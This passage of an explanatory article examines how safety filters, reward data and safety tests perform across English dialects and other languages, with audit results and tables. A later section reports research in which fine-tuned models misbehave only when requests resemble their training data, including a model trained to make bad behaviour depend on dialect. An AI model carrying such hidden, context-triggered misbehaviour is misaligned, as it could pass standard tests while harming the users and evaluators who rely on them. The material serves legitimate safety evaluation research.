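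It also put dialect features into replies to people who had written in SAE. In one run, the replies to Singaporean users had more than nine times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages. Kou and colleagues then designed pairs that penalised both errors. These largely solved the first problem and reduced the second, but the small model still met only two of the five targets the researchers had set in advance. The method worked much less well on Qwen3 8B. *DiaLLM* (2026), another attempt to make models write in national varieties of English, found that training on reward scores did no better than training on examples.

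All this data teaches a model which reply sounds right. Data can correct a misreading only if it shows what the speaker wanted done. A thousand more British messages about the first floor would not help if American raters scored the replies, and could reinforce the American reading. Developers could ask people to write a request in their own words and separately record what they want done, before any model sees the request. The same people could then check the result.

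Requests labelled with what the speaker meant are expensive to collect, especially in a dialect with few speakers, but a small set could be used to test reward models and judges before anyone uses such data for training. A few hundred would show whether a judge approves bookings that the speaker didn't want.

Developers would also have to decide what to do when speakers disagree. Li and de Wynter settled each point by majority vote, a common practice that makes sense for a question such as whether a reply is cut off but is riskier for the meaning of an instruction. If two of three speakers read "quite urgent" as "today" and the third reads it as "this week", a model trained on the majority label learns that the phrase means "today". A model trained on all three answers would learn that the usual reading is wrong about a third of the time, which an agent needs to know when deciding whether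 to ask for clarification.

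## Do safety filters and safety tests work equally well across varieties?

Safety filters, which screen prompts or replies for harmful content, usually score each message separately and block it if the score crosses a fixed threshold. If a dialect raises every message's score slightly, the filter will block some harmless messages. By contrast, raising two replies' scores equally doesn't change which one a reward model ranks higher.

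A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive blocks something harmless, so a dialect speaker may not get ordinary help. A false negative lets something harmful through, which might be abuse aimed at speakers of the same dialect. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common.

### How one threshold produces different errors

Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. Its developers try it on 100 harmless and 100 harmful messages, each written in two dialects, A and B. Every message scores 0.2 higher in B:

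| Score in A | Score in B | Harmless messages | Harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 30 |

In A, the filter blocks 10 harmless messages and misses 30 harmful ones. In B, it blocks 40 and misses 10. Its overall accuracy, 80% in A and 75% in B, barely reflects this difference. Most messages in daily use are harmless, so the false positives add up. If 100 of every 10,000 messages are harmful, the filter blocks 990 harmless messages in A and 3,960 in B.

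A threshold of 0.7 for dialect B alone would give both dialects the same errors, but the filter would first have to recognise which dialect a message is in. If the threshold were 0.7 for both dialects, the filter would miss 70 of the 100 harmful messages in dialect A.

Separate thresholds help only if the filter can distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones in both dialects. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the AUC is 0.86 in both dialects. If it were close to 0.5 in one of them, no threshold would help that dialect's speakers much.

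### Image filters in five dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, an audit from August, tested filters for image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects. Two open filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation service then judged every version:

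| Variety | NSFW-T: harmless blocked | NSFW-T: harmful missed | LatentGuard: harmless blocked | LatentGuard: harmful missed | OpenAI: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 28.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
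| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 26.8% | 6.5% | 58.3% | 74.6% |

OpenAI's service blocked less than 0.3% of the harmless prompts in every variety. It missed slightly more harmful prompts in most of the dialects than in SAE, where it missed 70%. It caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian.

NSFW-T handled AAE much as the imaginary filter handles dialect B, blocking twice as many harmless prompts as in SAE and missing fewer harmful ones. The results were worse for Chicano English, where it blocked nearly three times as many harmless prompts but caught only a few more harmful ones. In Jamaican English, it made fewer errors of both kinds than in SAE. The results depend heavily on the filter and the dialect, although Kim and colleagues describe a general "dialect penalty". They also count LatentGuard's higher detection of harmful dialect prompts as over-flagging, even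 though a filter is supposed to catch those prompts.

Any unfamiliar text might confuse a filter, so the researchers used misspellings as a control. They used CLIP, a model that represents similar texts as nearby points, to measure how far each dialect prompt was from its SAE original. Then they added random typing errors to the original until it had moved about as far, and averaged the results over five sets of errors. The misspellings changed the share of harmless prompts that NSFW-T blocked by less than half a percentage point. Chicano English raised that share by 28 percentage points and AAE by 17, so this kind of unfamiliarity can't explain those increases.

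Unfamiliarity explains more of the other filters' gaps. OpenAI's service missed harmful prompts 4.6 percentage points more often in Jamaican English than in SAE, and equally distant misspellings accounted for 2.8 of those points. LatentGuard blocked harmless prompts 4.3 points more often in AAE than in SAE, and misspellings accounted for 3.1 of those points.

One harmless prompt describes a young boy in mid-air on a skateboard. NSFW-T scored it 0.05 in Standard American English (SAE), 0.04 with misspellings and 0.92 in African American English (AAE). But the AAE version also has the boy doing a "sick" trick "and stuff", informal wording that speakers of many varieties use. The misspelled version controls for unusual text but not for slang, so some of the increase in the score may come from informality rather than dialect.

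No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. The researchers had a second model translate them back into SAE, and OpenAI's service gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict 98.9% of the time. This is good evidence that rewriting the prompts in dialect preserved what they asked for, but weaker evidence that the filters were reacting to dialect, because translating back can also remove any slang that the first model added.

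Some safeguards change the picture instead of blocking the prompt. PromptGuard, for example, adds a fixed safety signal to the text that guides the image generator. Without a safeguard, the generator's pictures were about equally safe in every variety. PromptGuard seemed to make harmless pictures depart from the request for 20% of SAE prompts and 40% to 50% of prompts in each dialect, including Indian English. These percentages come from an automatic comparison of picture and text, which also picks up ordinary losses of image quality. If they are roughly right, many dialect speakers would receive the wrong picture with no sign that a safeguard had caused it.

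The researchers also retrained a filter of the same design as NSFW-T. When it was trained only on SAE, its false positive rates in the dialects differed from the SAE rate by 11.5 points on average. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, or roughly 40 prompts, the difference fell below 0.2 points. So few prompts may not be enough in practice, because the same model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. The retrained filters also classified nearly every prompt correctly, perhaps because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and were easy to tell apart. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a newer filter, apply a similar idea on a larger scale. They include both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages, so that the language itself doesn't indicate harm.

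### Hate speech in eleven languages

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, and three language models trained as filters (PolyGuard and a small and a larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard). Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the test messages. The harmful messages expressed hatred without slurs or insults, while the harmless ones resembled hate speech but did something else, such as quoting a hateful remark to object to it.

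The researchers compared each system's AUC with how accurately individual native speakers had labelled the same messages. The systems did reliably worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers were easier to match because they had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless messages as hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, which scored 0.85 against the speakers' 0.90, a difference just within the margin of error.

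These are the two error rates for some of the systems and languages:

| Language | Classifier: harmless flagged | Classifier: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8% | 42.1% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 41.9% | 54.3% | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
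| Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% | 25.6% | 12.3% | 63.6% | 3.6% |
| Arabic | 43.9% | 51.7% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The classifier is a real example of the threshold problem. Its typical score for a harmless message was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, but it used a threshold of 0.5 for both. It therefore flagged more harmless messages in Portuguese and missed more hate in French. Changing the threshold would not fix PolyGuard's errors in Arabic, where it flagged more harmless messages than in any other language and missed more hate than in any language except Hindi. A threshold that reduced one of these errors would increase the other.

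Qwen3Guard had its lowest false positive rate in Hindi, but it also missed more than three quarters of the hate written in Hindi, so the false positive rate alone is misleading. The larger Qwen3Guard model did no better than the small one in Hindi, where the AUC stayed at 0.54, and only slightly better in Arabic, where it rose from 0.55 to 0.59. Across the other nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

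Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems judge messages largely by their surface form rather than by what they do. The results fit that view but don't prove it. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were built to judge requests to AI assistants under a broad policy, so they might flag a quoted insult by design. That design would not explain why they missed so much more hate in Arabic and Hindi. All three researchers also have an interest in this conclusion, because they are connected with a company that develops filters based on behaviour.

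The labels that filters learn from can be biased too. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and others found that models trained on common hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets. Labellers called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they knew the writer's likely dialect.

### What a filter trained for Taiwan caught

A filter that handles a language well on average can still misjudge how people use that language in one place. The Mandarin word *xífù*, for example, usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested several filters on 665 Taiwanese prompts, 133 of them unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the unsafe prompts.

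About 69% of those misses were gossip-style questions, a form common on Taiwanese internet forums. The writer seems to ask for information but is really insulting a group or inviting others to do so. As with the hints that agents overlook, the grammar doesn't show the writer's purpose.

Qwen3Guard had the opposite problem at its stricter setting. It wrongly blocked 21 prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which the Taiwanese labellers considered ordinary political discussion.

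Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard 3 further on local prompts to make TWGuard. They also trained a version on far fewer prompts:

| Filter | Unsafe prompts missed, of 133 | Safe prompts blocked, of 532 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 14 |
| TWGuard, 16,267 training prompts | 8 | 1 |
| Smaller version, 1,078 training prompts | 3 | 9 |

Training TWGuard took only one graphics card, but labelling the data took more work. Automatic tools picked out 2,939 prompts from Taiwanese chats and forum posts, and at least two people labelled each one and discussed any disagreements. People also checked unsafe prompts that a language model had written, and kept 633. Most of the other training prompts were rated low-risk by the automatic tools. The smaller version's results suggest that a region could manage with much less data if it can accept a few more false alarms.

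TWGuard's scores are probably somewhat too high. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, and the researchers had no separate Taiwanese test. They chose the safe prompts from ones that automatic tools had rated as low-risk, which may make them easier to classify than everyday messages. Local training didn't seem to harm the filter elsewhere, since its score also rose on ToxicChat, a general test in another language.

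Using language models as labellers can cut the work further. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, had six people fluent in Singlish, a colloquial form of Singaporean English, label 50 examples. They then chose the three models that agreed most with these people and used the models' majority vote to label all 1,341 examples. The finished test revealed clear errors by safety filters. For example, most of the 13 filters tested treated a phrase about jumping onto the train track as a sign of self-harm, when Singlish speakers use it to express frustration. But the labelling models can mislabel Singlish too, and 50 examples are too few to reveal every expression they get wrong.

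### Testing the model in more than one dialect

Besides using filters, developers run safety tests on the model itself, giving it prompts and scoring how it behaves. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher gave Qwen2.5-14B pairs of prompts that made the same request in SAE and AAE, collected ten replies to each prompt, and had GPT-4o score them. The ordinary model behaved almost identically in the two dialects.

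The researcher also tested a version that others had trained on questions in SAE answered with bad medical advice. Training on bad examples from one subject can make a model behave badly on others too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. On most of the prompts, this version behaved better on average when the request was in AAE. The bad behaviour seemed to depend partly on whether the request resembled the training data. In a further test, the researcher confirmed that a model can learn to make bad behaviour depend on dialect.

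This experiment tested one model family with only a few prompts, some of which didn't fit the pattern. One language model wrote the AAE versions and another scored the replies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that tests of emergent misalignment typically use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, so the measured rates depend on which questions the researchers choose. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that these results also depend heavily on superficial features of the training data, such as the length of the replies.

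Larger experiments support the general point, though they don't involve dialect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, were all harmful and the other dishes were all safe. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the same questions had a setting related to the sea. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In another experiment, 10,000 examples of good behaviour stopped the misalignment on standard tests but not on prompts that resembled the original bad data.

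*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on well-behaved examples, and not just on bad ones, can lead to misbehaviour. This happens mostly on the subject the well-behaved examples cover, so a general test may miss it.

A developer who tests only in SAE therefore learns mainly how the model behaves in SAE. A pass in SAE is still some evidence about AAE, as the ordinary Qwen model shows, but the developer can't tell how strong that evidence is without testing at least a sample in AAE. Testing only in AAE can also mislead, since it would have made the version trained on bad advice look safer than it was for most users.

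### How many varieties a test needs

Testing more varieties raises the chance of finding a gap that isn't real. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten varieties. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that with 100 cases per variety, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points on average through chance alone. For an 80% chance of detecting one variety with an error rate ten points higher, a test needs about 200 cases per variety, or about 800 if the difference is five points.

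Harmless and harmful messages need separate sets of cases. Testing ten varieties with 200 cases of each kind per variety takes 4,000 cases, and the more sensitive test takes 16,000. If two speakers each spend two minutes checking every case, the smaller test takes about 270 hours of work and the larger one about 1,070. Writing every case in six forms of politeness, as KoPAS did for its Korean tasks, would multiply these figures by six.

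Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If a model behaves well in 100 independent replies in one dialect, its true failure rate in that dialect could be as high as about 3%. An agent that carries out thousands of instructions a day could fail often at that rate.

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, with results within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. Even with several governments involved, most languages had only a few people to check the replies, and each language was tested in a single run.

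The participants also found that prompts had to be adapted to each culture, not just translated literally. Replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct refusals, which speakers might consider impolite. A grader that looks for the local equivalent of "I can't help with that" could therefore miss a refusal.

Tests that use parallel prompts need fewer cases, because researchers can count how often the verdict changes between two versions of the same request. But parallel prompts usually start from English, so they leave out expressions and problems that have no English counterpart. A test could use parallel prompts to measure differences between varieties, and a smaller set of prompts written by local speakers to find what the translations missed.

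Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief suggests full testing for some languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. People who write and grade tests on the most dangerous subjects need fluency in the language and technical expertise, and few have both.

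The tiers would leave many dialects with little testing, because dialects tend to have fewer speakers and less political weight than national languages. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends reporting results separately for each language and, where relevant, each dialect. A company in Singapore could then see whether anyone had tested a model in Singaporean English before giving the model access to its files.
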